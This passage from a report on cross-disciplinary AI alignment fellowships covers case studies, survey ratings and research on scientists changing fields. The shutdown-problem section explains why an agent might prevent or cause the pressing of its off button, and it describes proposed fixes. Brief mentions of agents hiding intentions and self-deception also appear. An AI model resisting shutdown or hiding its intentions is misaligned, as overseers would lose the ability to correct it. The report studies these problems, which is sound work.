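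Another experiment in the paper is better evidence than the fractal. In Mess3, the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief state, so a network that stored only its next-letter forecast would contain the same fractal. The other experiment used a process that prints two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. The network evidently stored more than that forecast, because the distances between its internal representations matched the distances between belief states much more closely than they matched the distances between next-digit forecasts (R² of 0.95 versus 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match).

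The systems were tiny, with at most five hidden states and three tokens, and the team had not shown how the network updated its beliefs. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that the network's attention heads, which draw on earlier tokens, carry out an approximate form of this updating.

A harder problem was how many numbers a belief can require. Suppose a text depends on five independent things, each with three possible states. There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a belief about all of them together takes 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs take two numbers each, or ten in total. Shai, Riechers and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers learn factored representations* that transformers learn the compact version. The models start with it even when the parts are not really independent,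 and add the missing detail later.

Three papers from 2026 looked for belief states under more realistic conditions. One of them, Levinson's *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a Google language model processing ordinary text. Five of 13 candidate structures passed at least one version of the main test. In a separate test that altered the model's activity, however, randomly assembled control groups scored about as well as most of the candidates. Levinson, who had a scholarship from Shai and Riechers's organisation, calls the evidence preliminary.

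*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026, Columbia University) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote ordinary prose while being secretly nudged in one of eight directions. Every 20 tokens or so, the nudge moved to a neighbouring direction on a ring. A small network trained on this text could identify the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was generated. The network had also arranged the eight directions in the order of the ring, which fitted its activity better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. A control network trained on the same eight directions in no particular order tracked them nearly as well, so most of the tracking did not depend on learning the ring.

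In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six publicly available language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of which were new. They could read the belief states from the models' activity with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When they replaced a model's belief state with another, its predictions shifted to match. This suggests the model uses this part of its activity, although they concede the effect might come entirely from the part of the belief state that determines the next token. They also chose processes that are fairly easy to predict.

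The research continues. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to two agents that respond to each other. Shai and Riechers have founded an organisation, Simplex, and mentor fellows at MATS. The British government's Alignment Project partly funded the study by Balcells and colleagues. The research is still only indirectly relevant to safety. Shai hopes that a better theory will produce better tests of interpretability tools and of AI systems' abilities, but he told Filan that applying it to the largest models would take an enormous amount of work.

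The theory and a precise prediction came from physics, while people in alignment suggested the project and provided much of the practical knowledge. An outsider to the theory had to persuade its experts that the project was worth trying, so it was not fellow-led in the usual sense. Riechers spent early 2024 at MATS, where he learned the machine learning he needed, while Shai was a PIBBSS affiliate. Riechers also passed up a job in Spain that would have led to tenure.

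### Tort law and catastrophic risk

Weil teaches tort law, which determines when people must pay for harm they have caused, at Touro University in New York. He had known about the risks from AI for more than a decade but thought of them as a technical problem that a lawyer could do little to help solve. He was the only lawyer in the 2023 PIBBSS cohort. His mentor, Alan Chan of the Canadian research institute Mila, helped him understand the technology.

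The question was probably Weil's own. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he called tort law a natural choice because he already taught it. He thought many of the faults he had found were in tort law generally. He could in principle have written the paper without mentioning AI, he thought, but the danger from AI made the faults serious enough to be worth fixing.

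Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the idea that companies would be more careful if they expected to pay for the harm they caused. His summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, describes two obstacles in American law. First, victims generally have to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care, and courts don't count the decision to build a system as such a failure. Second, most of the expected harm comes from disasters so large that nobody could pay for the damage or nobody would be left to sue.

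Weil proposes *strict liability* to address the first obstacle. Under this rule, which courts already apply to abnormally dangerous activities, a company pays for harm even if it was careful. His proposal for disasters whose damages a company couldn't pay is more unusual. He wants courts to add punitive damages to smaller cases, so that companies pay in advance for the larger risk they took.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, which its developer could never pay, so the expected harm is $100 million. Suppose it also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident whose victims can sue. To make the developer face the whole expected cost, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, since $10 billion × 1/100 = $100 million.

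American courts have never based punitive damages on a disaster that did not happen, and they normally require malicious or reckless conduct. Weil thinks a legislature would probably have to change this, but he also says that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. In addition, wrongful death law in nearly every state does not compensate for the value of life to the person who died. Under a literal reading, damages for a quick and painless human extinction would therefore be zero, though Weil doesn't expect a court to read the law that way.

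Readers of Weil's summary pointed out that the incentive might get a company to work hard to prevent small accidents, which lead to lawsuits, without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil agreed that this was a danger. He would award the extra damages only to the extent that precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. He also accepted that the scheme would do little if no smaller accidents came before a catastrophe.

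Lawyers and policymakers have taken up the subject, though many disagree with Weil. Three scholars argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals with the core problem more directly. According to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by Weil in February, he regularly advises legislators. In July the Future of Life Institute released the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states that would impose strict liability for catastrophes caused by the most advanced models. This is close to half of Weil's proposal, but strict liability for dangerous activities is an old doctrine, so the institute could have reached it without him.

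Some senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability for its misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Other proposals would weaken liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would protect developers who published safety reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, where Weil is a non-resident fellow, argue that liability is of limited use against many of the most serious risks. They note that California's newer AI law caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. In October, Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) still called for changes to the law.

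### The shutdown problem

Thornley, by contrast, took up a problem that alignment researchers had described years earlier. They wanted an AI agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, never tries to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. A robot whose only goal is clean floors has a reason to stop people from pressing its button, because it can't clean once it is off. Rewarding it for being off would instead give it a reason to press the button itself.

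Thornley worked on the shutdown problem during the philosophers' fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, applying decision theory, the study of what it is rational to prefer and choose. In *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, which the center lists as an October 2023 draft, he proved that agents meeting a few innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

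Such a proof is useful partly because it shows what designers would have to give up. One of the conditions is that, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley proposed dropping this condition. People often have no settled preference between two very different things, such as a career in law and a career in music, and a tiny pay rise for lawyers would not give them one. If they were exactly indifferent, the pay rise would make them prefer law. Thornley's agent would similarly have no preference between shutting down early and shutting down late, so it would not sacrifice anything to change the time. Among outcomes with the same shutdown time, it would still prefer the one in which it did its job better.

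Many alignment researchers had assumed that capable agents could not have gaps in their preferences, because others could exploit such agents. Thornley had already challenged that assumption in his first draft for the fellowship, *There are No Coherence Theorems*, by arguing that no theorem establishes it. Here, someone from another field corrected a premise that many newcomers to alignment would have learned from their mentors.

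In 2024 he and four colleagues tested a training method on simple agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. The method reduced an agent's reward if it kept choosing the same length of run. The agents learned to collect coins well and to choose more or less at random between short and long runs, as the theory required. These agents don't understand what shutdown is, though, so the experiment can't show that a far more capable system would not interfere with its shutdown button.

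### Three shorter projects

For a 2024 project, Clarke studied the features that sparse autoencoders find in a network's activity. If features occurred independently, two that each appear on 1% of words would appear together on about one word in 10,000. Clarke found that co-occurrence is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that some features appear together far more often than this calculation predicts. A researcher who interprets features one at a time could therefore miss something that only a group of them represents.

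The subject is still current in 2026. Levinson, for example, searches for belief states by looking for groups of features that together represent one variable. But little in Clarke's question or finding seems specifically biomedical. PIBBSS credits his background with "valuable methodological rigor", which a careful scientist from another field could presumably have brought too. The case is therefore closer to an ordinary change of career than to the import of an idea.

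Mainali's project a year earlier relied much more on the home field. Some neuroscientists treat the simultaneous activity of many neurons as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and study the shapes these points form as an animal sees or does different things. Mainali applied such methods to language models. Mainali and the mentor, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, probably both influenced the choice of question, because this seems to be the 2023 project that grew out of a mentor's general enthusiasm for neuroscience and interpretability. Kirchner strongly believed that the findings were important for interpretability researchers.

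An anonymous fellow in the same cohort, whose comments fit Mainali's project closely, was more cautious. According to Nora and Dusan, the fellow learned that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might not translate into anything useful. The fellow still thought the geometry of neural populations was a good candidate to add to existing interpretability methods.

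The comment doesn't name the methods that failed, but they probably failed because they were designed for problems that language models don't have. Neuroscientists usually record a small sample of an animal's neurons, and the same picture produces a slightly different response each time the animal sees it. Many of their methods exist to deal with missing neurons and noise. In a language model, researchers can read every number exactly, and the same input normally produces the same activity, so there is no noise to average out. Looking at shapes still works in language models, as the work on belief states shows, although Shai and Riechers's version came with a theory of which shape to expect.

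Lutz had studied how army ants behave collectively. These ants can link their bodies into a bridge over a gap, although no single ant plans the bridge or could build one. In *How not to evolve a predatory AI superorganism? Look to the ants*, Lutz asked whether groups of language models might likewise develop abilities that even a single, more powerful model lacks. If so, a developer who tested each model separately might miss a dangerous ability. The project included a range of experiments, but the organisers' description does not include the results.

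The question clearly came from Lutz's research on ants, but others in the cohort were asking similar ones. Sambita Modak used ideas from evolutionary theory to study groups of interacting language models, and Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier studied the risks of such groups and ways to detect them. Lutz's subject was therefore less unusual than the title suggests. The overlap also suggests that the problem was gaining recognition in 2023, which would have made it a good time for an expert on ants to join.

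### Familiar problems and unfamiliar methods

| Case | Who chose the question | What the home field supplied | Was the problem already recognised? | Visible follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai and Riechers | A go-between suggested the match; they developed it | A theory of ideal prediction | Yes, what networks represent | Several papers, some by outsiders |
| Weil | Apparently Weil | Legal doctrine and its economics | Yes, catastrophic risk | Legal debate and proposed laws |
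| Thornley | Apparently Thornley, within the fellowship's limits | Decision theory | Yes, shutdown | A training method, tested on simple agents |
| Clarke | Unclear | General scientific training | Yes, how features behave | Continuing interest in groups of features |
| Mainali | Probably Mainali, from a mentor's broad interest | Geometry of neural activity | Yes, interpretability | None clearly due to this project |
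| Lutz | Apparently Lutz | Collective behaviour of ants | Only partly | None clearly due to this project |

In four of the six cases, researchers applied a method from their own field to a problem that alignment researchers already recognised. Only Lutz seems to have brought both a question and a method, and Clarke worked on a recognised problem without obviously importing anything from another field. Some other projects in the 2023 cohort also followed the most common pattern. Tom Ringstrom used the mathematics of control to model agents that hide their intentions. George Deane took an explanation of self-delusion from the cognitive sciences and asked whether AI systems might deceive themselves.

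An important alternative to using either a mentor's question or a fellow's question is therefore for alignment researchers to supply a problem and the fellow to decide how to attack it. "What do language models represent?" is broad enough that a physicist, a neuroscientist and a biomedical researcher could all work on it without doing the same project. The ecologist's lake project fits this description, because alignment researchers already want warning signs and she has a way of finding them that most of those researchers have never used.

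The source of the method seems to matter more for novelty than who chose the question. Thornley worked on an old problem, but his treatment of it differed a good deal from what alignment researchers expected. Weil knew of nobody who had proposed using tort law for uninsurable risks. Lutz's question came more directly from a home field than Thornley's did, but no answer has been published, so it's impossible to tell whether it led to anything as new. Nothing in these cases suggests that fellows have to invent the problem to produce original work.

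There is weak evidence that recognised problems are taken up faster. Shai and Riechers started working together in about autumn 2023 and published the next spring, and by 2026 outsiders were testing their theory on realistic text. Interpretability researchers were already arguing about whether language models contain a model of the world, so they could use the results. Of the two projects without clear follow-up, one addressed the least established problem of all the cases. But the other, Mainali's, addressed a familiar problem, so familiarity evidently isn't enough. Time to continue the work may help more, since Shai and Riechers could keep working together for years, while Mainali and Lutz had a three-month fellowship.

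Uptake also depends on the audience. Legislators and law professors already knew what strict liability was, so they could be interested in Weil's proposal without accepting a particular theory of alignment. A fellow's home field can help in this way even if alignment researchers make little use of the result. It helps an ecologist less, since ecology departments can't do much to make neural networks safer.

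### The projects nobody advertises

These cases are a small and favourable sample. People write papers and give interviews about projects that worked, and organisers have good reasons to retell those successes. PIBBSS highlights five pieces of research in its appeal to donors. Two came from affiliates, and only three began in the summer fellowship, which had supported about 50 people by then. PIBBSS also quotes Kirchner's praise for Mainali in the appeal, but doesn't mention the warning about methods that fail to carry over. Weil and Gietelink Oldenziel were on PIBBSS's board when it published the appeal.

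This selection could partly explain the pattern. Donors can easily see why a physicist's theory of prediction might help with understanding a machine that predicts text. A project whose question makes sense only to people in the home field is harder to advertise, so it would be less likely to become a famous case, even if it had gone equally well.

The full project lists partly remedy this because they include people who had little to show. Erin Cooper, the only 2023 fellow with no written work, planned to distinguish manipulative from honest communication between AI systems and their users, and then to ask when users can justifiably trust an AI. This was a recognised problem that suited a conceptual approach, so it looked at least as promising as Lutz's. We can't tell from the list whether something went wrong with the project or Cooper simply had other commitments.

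Some researchers found less than they had hoped for. Martín Soto looked for a decision-making algorithm that met a list of requirements, and found one that met many of them but not some important ones. Guillaume Corlouer compared a mathematical theory of learning with the way simple models train. The theory held in some situations and seemed to conflict with the simulations in others. These results are useful because other researchers can learn from exactly where each approach stopped working.

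In 2024, PIBBSS singled out six of its 12 fellows, including Clarke, for particular praise. The other six included Baram Sosis, who "attempted to apply" theories of limited rationality to what language models believe while they reason, and Nadine Spychala, a part-time fellow who did a preliminary study of whether measures of emergence could help with safety tests. Neither description includes a finding. The lack of a result does not necessarily mean a fellowship failed, since Shaun Raviv spent his studying AI safety as background for future journalism.

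Even complete lists leave out people who were never admitted. Filan remarked that this was the second time on his programme that one of Gietelink Oldenziel's unsolicited messages had changed somebody's career. Nobody has published how many other academics Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to, how many ignored him, or how many spent a few weeks on the idea and correctly decided that their theory had nothing to offer. The story of Shai and Riechers shows that such an approach can be very successful, but without those numbers an organiser can't use it to estimate how likely the next one is to succeed.

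## Surveys and first-person accounts of satisfaction

The case histories cover only a few fellows. Surveys reach many more, including people whose projects failed. Most programs ask participants at the end whether they would recommend the experience.

### The published ratings

MATS publishes the most detailed figures. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues) covers a cohort of 60 scholars, and a similar MATS report covers the following winter's 63. ERA, which runs a summer fellowship in Cambridge on risks to human survival, asked its 2023 fellows about specific benefits.

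| Program | Who chose the question | Who answered | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS, 2022 | Alignment researchers proposed it | 10 of 14 mentors | 8 called it an equally good or better use of their time; 6 of them, strictly better |
| PIBBSS, 2024 | Not reported | 8 mentors on outcomes, 9 on mentoring again | 6 of 8 rated outcomes 7/10 or above; 8 of 9 would probably mentor again |
| Refine, 2022 | Participants | All 5, according to Conjecture | All would highly recommend it |
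| AFFINE, 2026 | Participants, within theory | Not stated; 30 attended | 9.1/10 for recommending it |
| MATS, summer 2023 | Mentor, scholar or both | Not stated; Rocket and colleagues count 60 scholars | 8.9/10 for recommending it; 8.0 for mentors |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | Most often, the mentor shaped it | 56 or 61 of 63 scholars (the report gives both); mentors, number not stated | Scholars: 9.2/10 for recommending it, 8.1 for mentorship. Mentors: 8.2 for recommending it |
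| ERA, 2023 | Not reported; some fellows decided after arriving | Not stated; 24 fellows | 8.4/10 for knowledge gained, 7.1 for research skills, 7.7 for events |

Participants gave similar ratings to programmes with very different designs, so an organiser can't use these ratings to choose between the designs. AFFINE did not assign participants to mentors or require any output, and its average rating of 9.1 falls between those of two consecutive MATS cohorts. Refine's five participants also said it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done, although Refine scored 0 out of 5 by its own measure.

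Some of the figures also rest on very few people. In 2024, eight of nine PIBBSS mentors said they were "pretty likely" or "somewhat likely" to want to mentor again. Suppose that these nine are a random sample of all the people PIBBSS might recruit as mentors, and that a proportion *p* of them all would say the same. The lowest plausible *p* is the one at which eight or more out of nine would say yes only 2.5% of the time:

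9*p*⁸(1 − *p*) + *p*⁹ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.52.

The highest is the one at which eight or fewer would say yes only 2.5% of the time:

1 − *p*⁹ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.997.

The 95% interval for the true share therefore runs from about 52% to nearly 100%. The same method gives 35% to 97% for the six of eight mentors who rated outcomes at 7 or above, and 48% to 100% for Refine's five out of five.

These intervals account only for chance, not for missing responses. Four of PIBBSS's 14 mentors did not answer the 2022 survey. Of the ten who did, 80% found the fellowship at least as good a use of their time. That share would fall to 57% if all four of the others had disagreed, and rise to 86% if they had all agreed.

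A proper comparison would need far more people. If 90% of fellows were satisfied under one design and 80% under the other, organisers would need about 200 fellows in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Those 400 fellows would fill 20 cohorts the size of PIBBSS's first.

### Why almost everyone is satisfied

Everyone who answers these surveys chose to join their fellowship, and at MATS they also chose which mentors to work with. After the summer of 2023, MATS added a "Personal fit" section to its mentor descriptions because some mentors were much more hands-off than others, and staff wanted applicants to avoid those who wouldn't suit them.

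Sorting scholars by how much direction they want is sensible, but it makes the ratings much harder to interpret. If the sorting works, scholars who like freedom get hands-off mentors, scholars who want instructions get directive ones, and both groups are happy. An organiser who saw high ratings everywhere might conclude that the choice of design doesn't matter and move everyone to one design, which would make the scholars who preferred the other unhappy. The ratings also leave out people who never applied. An ecologist who wants to study lakes would probably not apply to a mentor with a fixed list of projects, so the average would not include her opinion of such lists.

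Former fellows who had a bad time are also less likely to fill in a survey. When MATS surveyed people from its first four programs in 2024, 72 (46%) replied. Of those, 82% called their peers either the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part. If none of the people who didn't reply would have agreed, the figure for everyone surveyed would be 38%. The true figure is surely higher, but nobody knows by how much. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of how the program selects fellows, warns that a later alumni survey leaned towards people who had stayed engaged and done well.

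Another problem is that the scale stops at 10, so two programs that both average about 9 may differ more than their scores do. In the summer of 2023, nobody rated MATS below 6, but the same cohort gave an average of only 6.8 to Alignment 201, a discussion course in the opening training phase. The course's *net promoter score*, the percentage of people who give 9 or 10 minus the percentage who give 6 or less, was −18, compared with +69 for the program as a whole. The following winter, more than half of the scholars wanted fewer group discussions on AI strategy.

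Fellows will criticise a program if asked something specific enough. Organisers could ask them whether they would have liked more, less or the same amount of say over their research question. The answers would not cluster at the top of a scale, as satisfaction ratings can, and would show whether fellows wanted more control or less. None of these programs seems to have published answers to such a question.

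General impressions may also affect more specific ratings. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* examines mentors' ratings of their fellows on four qualities, including research execution and commitment to the mission. The four ratings rose and fell together, and a single factor for overall quality accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation. Fellows may well rate programs in the same way, and those who enjoyed the summer are likely to rate their mentor and topic more generously.

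Rocket and colleagues came closest to having a comparison group when they asked scholars how much control they'd had over their research direction. About a quarter said "total creative control", about a quarter had worked on an assigned project or picked one from a list, and the rest were somewhere in between. Each extreme had perhaps 15 people, all in the same program over the same summer. But the retrospective reports only average satisfaction across all scholars, so readers can't tell which group was happier.

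Rocket and colleagues report that scholars who credited less of the program's value to their mentors were more likely to say they had become better at explaining how their research would reduce the risks from AI. Perhaps these scholars had to work out for themselves why their question mattered. Rocket and colleagues instead credit coaching and other parts of the program, and a correlation between two self-reports can't show which explanation is right.

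### What people wrote about guidance

Nora and Dusan published no ratings for the 2023 PIBBSS fellowship, but they quoted from the final survey. Two mentors were pleased with how little they had to do. One described weekly meetings in which the fellow mostly reported what he had found, and the mentor told him to carry on and offered resources and contacts. Another mentor learned a theorem the fellow had proved about when an agent would want to keep its own way of making decisions. This is better evidence than a score out of ten because the mentor names something they learned.

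Organisers choose which comments to publish, and a mentor whose fellow needed constant help may have written one they were less likely to choose. Most of these fellows were also near the end of a doctorate or past it. The comments are good evidence that some experienced researchers need little direction, but organisers can't use them to work out how to recognise such people in advance.

The PIBBSS fellows wrote more about working with other people than about who had picked their topic. One valued being able to ask questions and get criticism, both of the work's details and of whether it was worth doing. Another had seriously collaborated on research with five people they would not otherwise have worked with, and felt comfortable taking research questions to about 30 people. A program can provide critics and collaborators whether or not it lets fellows choose their research questions.

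MATS scholars had more to say about being steered. One from the winter cohort found their mentor's advice on research directions consistently good, and said they would have done "waaaaay less valuable research" alone. A scholar from the previous summer thought they would have worked on much less promising things without their mentor's sense of what was worth pursuing. They may be right, but they presumably learned what counts as valuable or promising from those mentors, and a scholar who had absorbed a mistaken view of the field would write the same thing.

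Others were content with very little steering. One summer scholar attributed only 20% of the program's value to the mentor. The scholar wrote that the mentor mostly listened and did not intervene, but introduced the team to people in the field and arranged an outside review of their paper. Rocket and colleagues note that many scholars who attributed a small share of the program's value to their mentors still reviewed them quite positively.

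Freedom also drew complaints. One winter scholar had a mentor who knew the project only in outline. The scholar found this "great for intellectual freedom and exploration" but thought more involvement could have been useful, and got help from another scholar and a research manager instead. Another scholar that winter had two mentors. One wanted the scholar just to write code and not ask about the larger purpose. The other was easier to get along with but left the direction quite open, so the scholar mostly had to work it out alone. This scholar experienced something like both mentor direction and research freedom within ten weeks and liked neither. They might have been happiest with a mentor who discussed the direction with them every week and left the decision to them.

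A commenter on Conjecture's post about Refine, who had taken part in the 2021–22 MATS pilot, remembered it as more open-ended than later cohorts. The commenter found this helpful at the time but was undecided about whether the later move towards apprenticeship was good or bad.

Many of these complaints are about mentors' attention more than their authority. In the alumni survey, too, the mentors who had provided less value were generally those with very little time for their scholars or less experience of mentoring. A fellow who says "I was left alone" may be objecting to having too few meetings, which an organiser could fix without taking away the fellow's choice of research question.

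The ERA program opened with a two-day workshop on existential risk in general, which influenced some fellows' research questions. Others said it might have changed their projects' direction if they had not already settled their questions. Fellows who choose a question before they arrive may therefore be satisfied with one they would have revised a week later.

Mentors' satisfaction is a poor guide to relevance too, even where mentors choose the questions. Many MATS mentors hoped before the winter program that it would advance their own research agendas, but far fewer reported afterwards that it had. MATS attributes this mostly to first-time mentors who expected too much of ten weeks. Mentors still rated their likelihood of recommending the program 8.2 on average, because many of them valued helping newcomers and learning to mentor. One mentor thought the mentoring experience had mattered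 more than the research.

### Money, company and office space

Fellows can love a program for reasons unrelated to who chose their research question. Money seems to matter less than one might expect, at least to those who attend. In the alumni survey, 30% of respondents said they would have attended MATS without a stipend. In an earlier survey, the average alumnus would have accepted $2,160 a month, less than half of the $4,800 that scholars received in winter 2023–24.

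MATS points out that these answers come only from people for whom the stipend was high enough. It had heard of one person who would have applied if the pay had been better. The pay might also deter an ecologist with a mortgage and two children. The stipend probably affects who comes more than how happy they are afterwards.

Fellows often rate their peers among the most valuable parts of a program. Among MATS alumni, 82% called their peers a significant part of the program's value or the most valuable part, compared with 72% for mentorship. In the winter cohort, 38% of scholars named mentorship as the most valuable part, and half of the others named their peers. Many ERA fellows also thought that contact with one another was the most important part of the fellowship. A month after the AFFINE seminar, participants were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from it.

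Fellows also value the office. PIBBSS fellows in 2024 praised the meals and atmosphere at their London office, and one called it "definitely an improvement" on working from home. A 2023 fellow wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages during about six weeks in the Prague office. The median MATS scholar in winter 2023–24 described the office, a renovated inn in Berkeley, as a significant portion of the program's value. A program that gives its fellows complete freedom but a dreary office and no lunch could easily get worse ratings than one that assigns every project.

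AFFINE published comments from five named participants. Xylix liked having time to wander through interesting ideas, and Haru Kim liked being able to think without having to produce anything immediately. Sean Herrington and Elias Schlie mainly praised the people they met, and Samuel Ratnam praised both the people and the environment for coming up with ideas. The first two comments are evidence that participants enjoyed freedom from deadlines, but none of the five directly mentions freedom from a mentor's choice of topic.

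### Dissatisfied fellows

The clearest criticism comes from the alumni survey, in which MATS asked people whether the program had harmed their careers. Many said no, but one called the experience "slightly negative" overall because it had left them feeling out of place in the AI safety community and less interested in the work. This person added that the discovery might have been useful and that the experience was not entirely MATS's fault.

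Another alumnus slightly strained relations with a PhD supervisor by leaving for a while to do something completely unrelated to the doctorate. Anyone who comes from another discipline runs this risk. Working on a question from the home field might reduce it, since the ecologist's supervisor would presumably object less to work on lakes than to work on language models. A third alumnus complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took quite a bit of time away from research. MATS uses such proposals partly to stop scholars from simply deferring to their mentors, so protecting their independence takes up some of their research time. None of the critical answers MATS published is about having to work on somebody else's question.

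PIBBSS, Conjecture and AFFINE quote no participants who regretted coming, and none of their participants seems to have expressed such regret publicly. The organisers' lists of things to improve suggest that people did complain. For example, after the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS wanted a more cohesive cohort and more support for fellows after they left. But the absence of a very unhappy participant may mean little in programs this small. If one person in 72 leaves with a negative view overall, about two in three seminars of 30 people would have no such person.

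## Statistical studies and experiments on research freedom in other sciences

Surveys and retrospectives from alignment fellowships cover a few dozen people at a time, usually without a comparison group. Researchers who study science itself have better data. They can follow thousands of scientists for decades and compare people who had different kinds of support, and in one case they randomly assigned experts to the ideas they would judge. Five of their studies are relevant to the four decisions in a fellowship: who proposes the question, who can veto it, who supplies missing skills and who judges the result.

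None of the five studies measures relevance to AI safety. Most measure success by citations, prizes or reviewers' scores, and a paper on how to train networks faster could collect thousands of citations without making AI any safer. The researchers studied mostly worked within established sciences, where journals and funders broadly agree on what good work looks like. They also had years of support rather than the three months of a fellowship. An effect found in these studies may be in the same direction in a fellowship, but there is little reason to expect it to be the same size.

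### Moving away from the home field

Every fellow in a cross-disciplinary program changes fields, at least for a few months. In "The pivot penalty in research" (*Nature*, 2025), Hill and colleagues measured how far millions of papers and patents departed from their authors' earlier work. The further a paper or patent departed, the less impact it tended to have. This *pivot penalty* appeared in nearly every field and had grown over the past five decades.

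They measured a pivot in papers by comparing the journals that a new paper cites with the journals its author had cited before. The size of the pivot is 1 minus the similarity between the two mixes of journals, so it is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no journal in common.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the references in the ecologist's earlier papers are to ecology journals and 20% to general science journals. Her paper on lakes and neural networks would cite 20% ecology, 20% general science and 60% machine learning. If each group counts as a single journal, the size of her pivot is

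1 − (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2) / (√(0.8² + 0.2²) × √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.6²)) ≈ 0.63.

A paper on the energy project might cite 70% ecology, 10% general science and 20% AI, which the same formula scores as a pivot of 0.04. The question her mentor proposed would therefore keep her much closer to her earlier work than the one she chose herself. The pivot penalty is a reason to prefer questions that use what a fellow already knows, whoever proposes them. It also affects who should supply missing skills, since a fellow who moves far from her earlier work will lack more of them.

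Researchers may change topic because their old one has run out of promising questions, in which case the move itself would explain little of the decline in impact. Hill and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at unexpected events that pushed or pulled researchers into new areas, including the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found a substantial penalty. Many of the people who turned to COVID-19 were also in a hurry, so they resemble fellows more than most scientists do.

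The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research papers, commissioned a review of an earlier version of the paper. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the reviewer praised the data but thought the paper should have explored the benefits of pivoting more. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty, since a paper that brings an idea to a new audience could take longer to collect citations. The reviewer was also concerned that the paper used journals instead of fields. This would be a serious problem in alignment, where researchers publish much of their work on forums and one machine-learning conference can cover everything from robotics to learning theory.

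Average impact may be the wrong measure for a program that hopes for one excellent project in 20. Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, could accept a high rate of failure if a few of the unusual ideas turned out to be very good. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) offers little support for that hope. It found that people who applied to doctoral programs outside their previous discipline were less likely to get in, and that those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to publish exceptionally successful work. But these applicants had little expertise to bring with them. A fellow with a doctorate in ecology can contribute far more from that field than someone who has just finished a first degree in it.

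In the same work, the admissions penalty was about three quarters smaller when one of an applicant's recommendation letters came from someone who published in the new discipline. This evidence is only suggestive, because stronger applicants may find it easier to get such letters. If the effect holds, an alignment mentor who didn't choose a fellow's question could still help the fellow a good deal afterwards by vouching for the work.

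There is also evidence that established researchers keep good outsiders away. When a star scientist dies, other people publish more in the star's subfield. According to *Toward a more scientific science* (2018), these additional papers are especially likely to be highly cited and often come from scientists new to the subfield. Intellectual and social barriers had apparently kept them out. This is a reason to be careful about giving a few prominent alignment researchers a veto over every question. But the newcomers usually came from neighbouring fields, so their success is weaker evidence about someone who moves from studying lakes to studying neural networks.

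### The price of a new topic

Mentors who publish lists of projects need people to leave their own topics and work on the listed ones. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to switch topics at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Scientists normally propose their own projects to the NIH, but it also sets money aside for particular subjects and calls for applications. Myers studied 453 of these calls, issued between 2006 and 2009.

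NIH staff told Myers that they used the calls largely to fund research in areas where the NIH had no active grants. Another reason, according to Thomas Insel, who directed the NIH's mental health institute, was that some innovative, risky science "may suffer in peer review" when scientists propose it themselves. A funder or mentor can use direction to protect strange ideas that a committee would reject, which complicates the usual argument that direction makes research more conventional.

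Myers used an algorithm to compare the text of each call with scientists' earlier papers. Two documents score as similar if they share topics, and rare topics count for more. A shared topic found in one document in 10,000 adds 100 times as much to the score as an equally prominent topic found in one in 100. He then modelled each scientist as weighing the expected reward against the burden of applying. The reward depends partly on how many rivals are likely to apply. If the model left out rivals, scientists would seem less interested in money than they are, because a generous call also attracts more competition.

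According to the abstract of an earlier version of the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a funder had to offer four times as much money, or about $1 million more per year, to get a scientist to move to a topic one standard deviation less similar to their existing work. Similarity mattered much more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as large an effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

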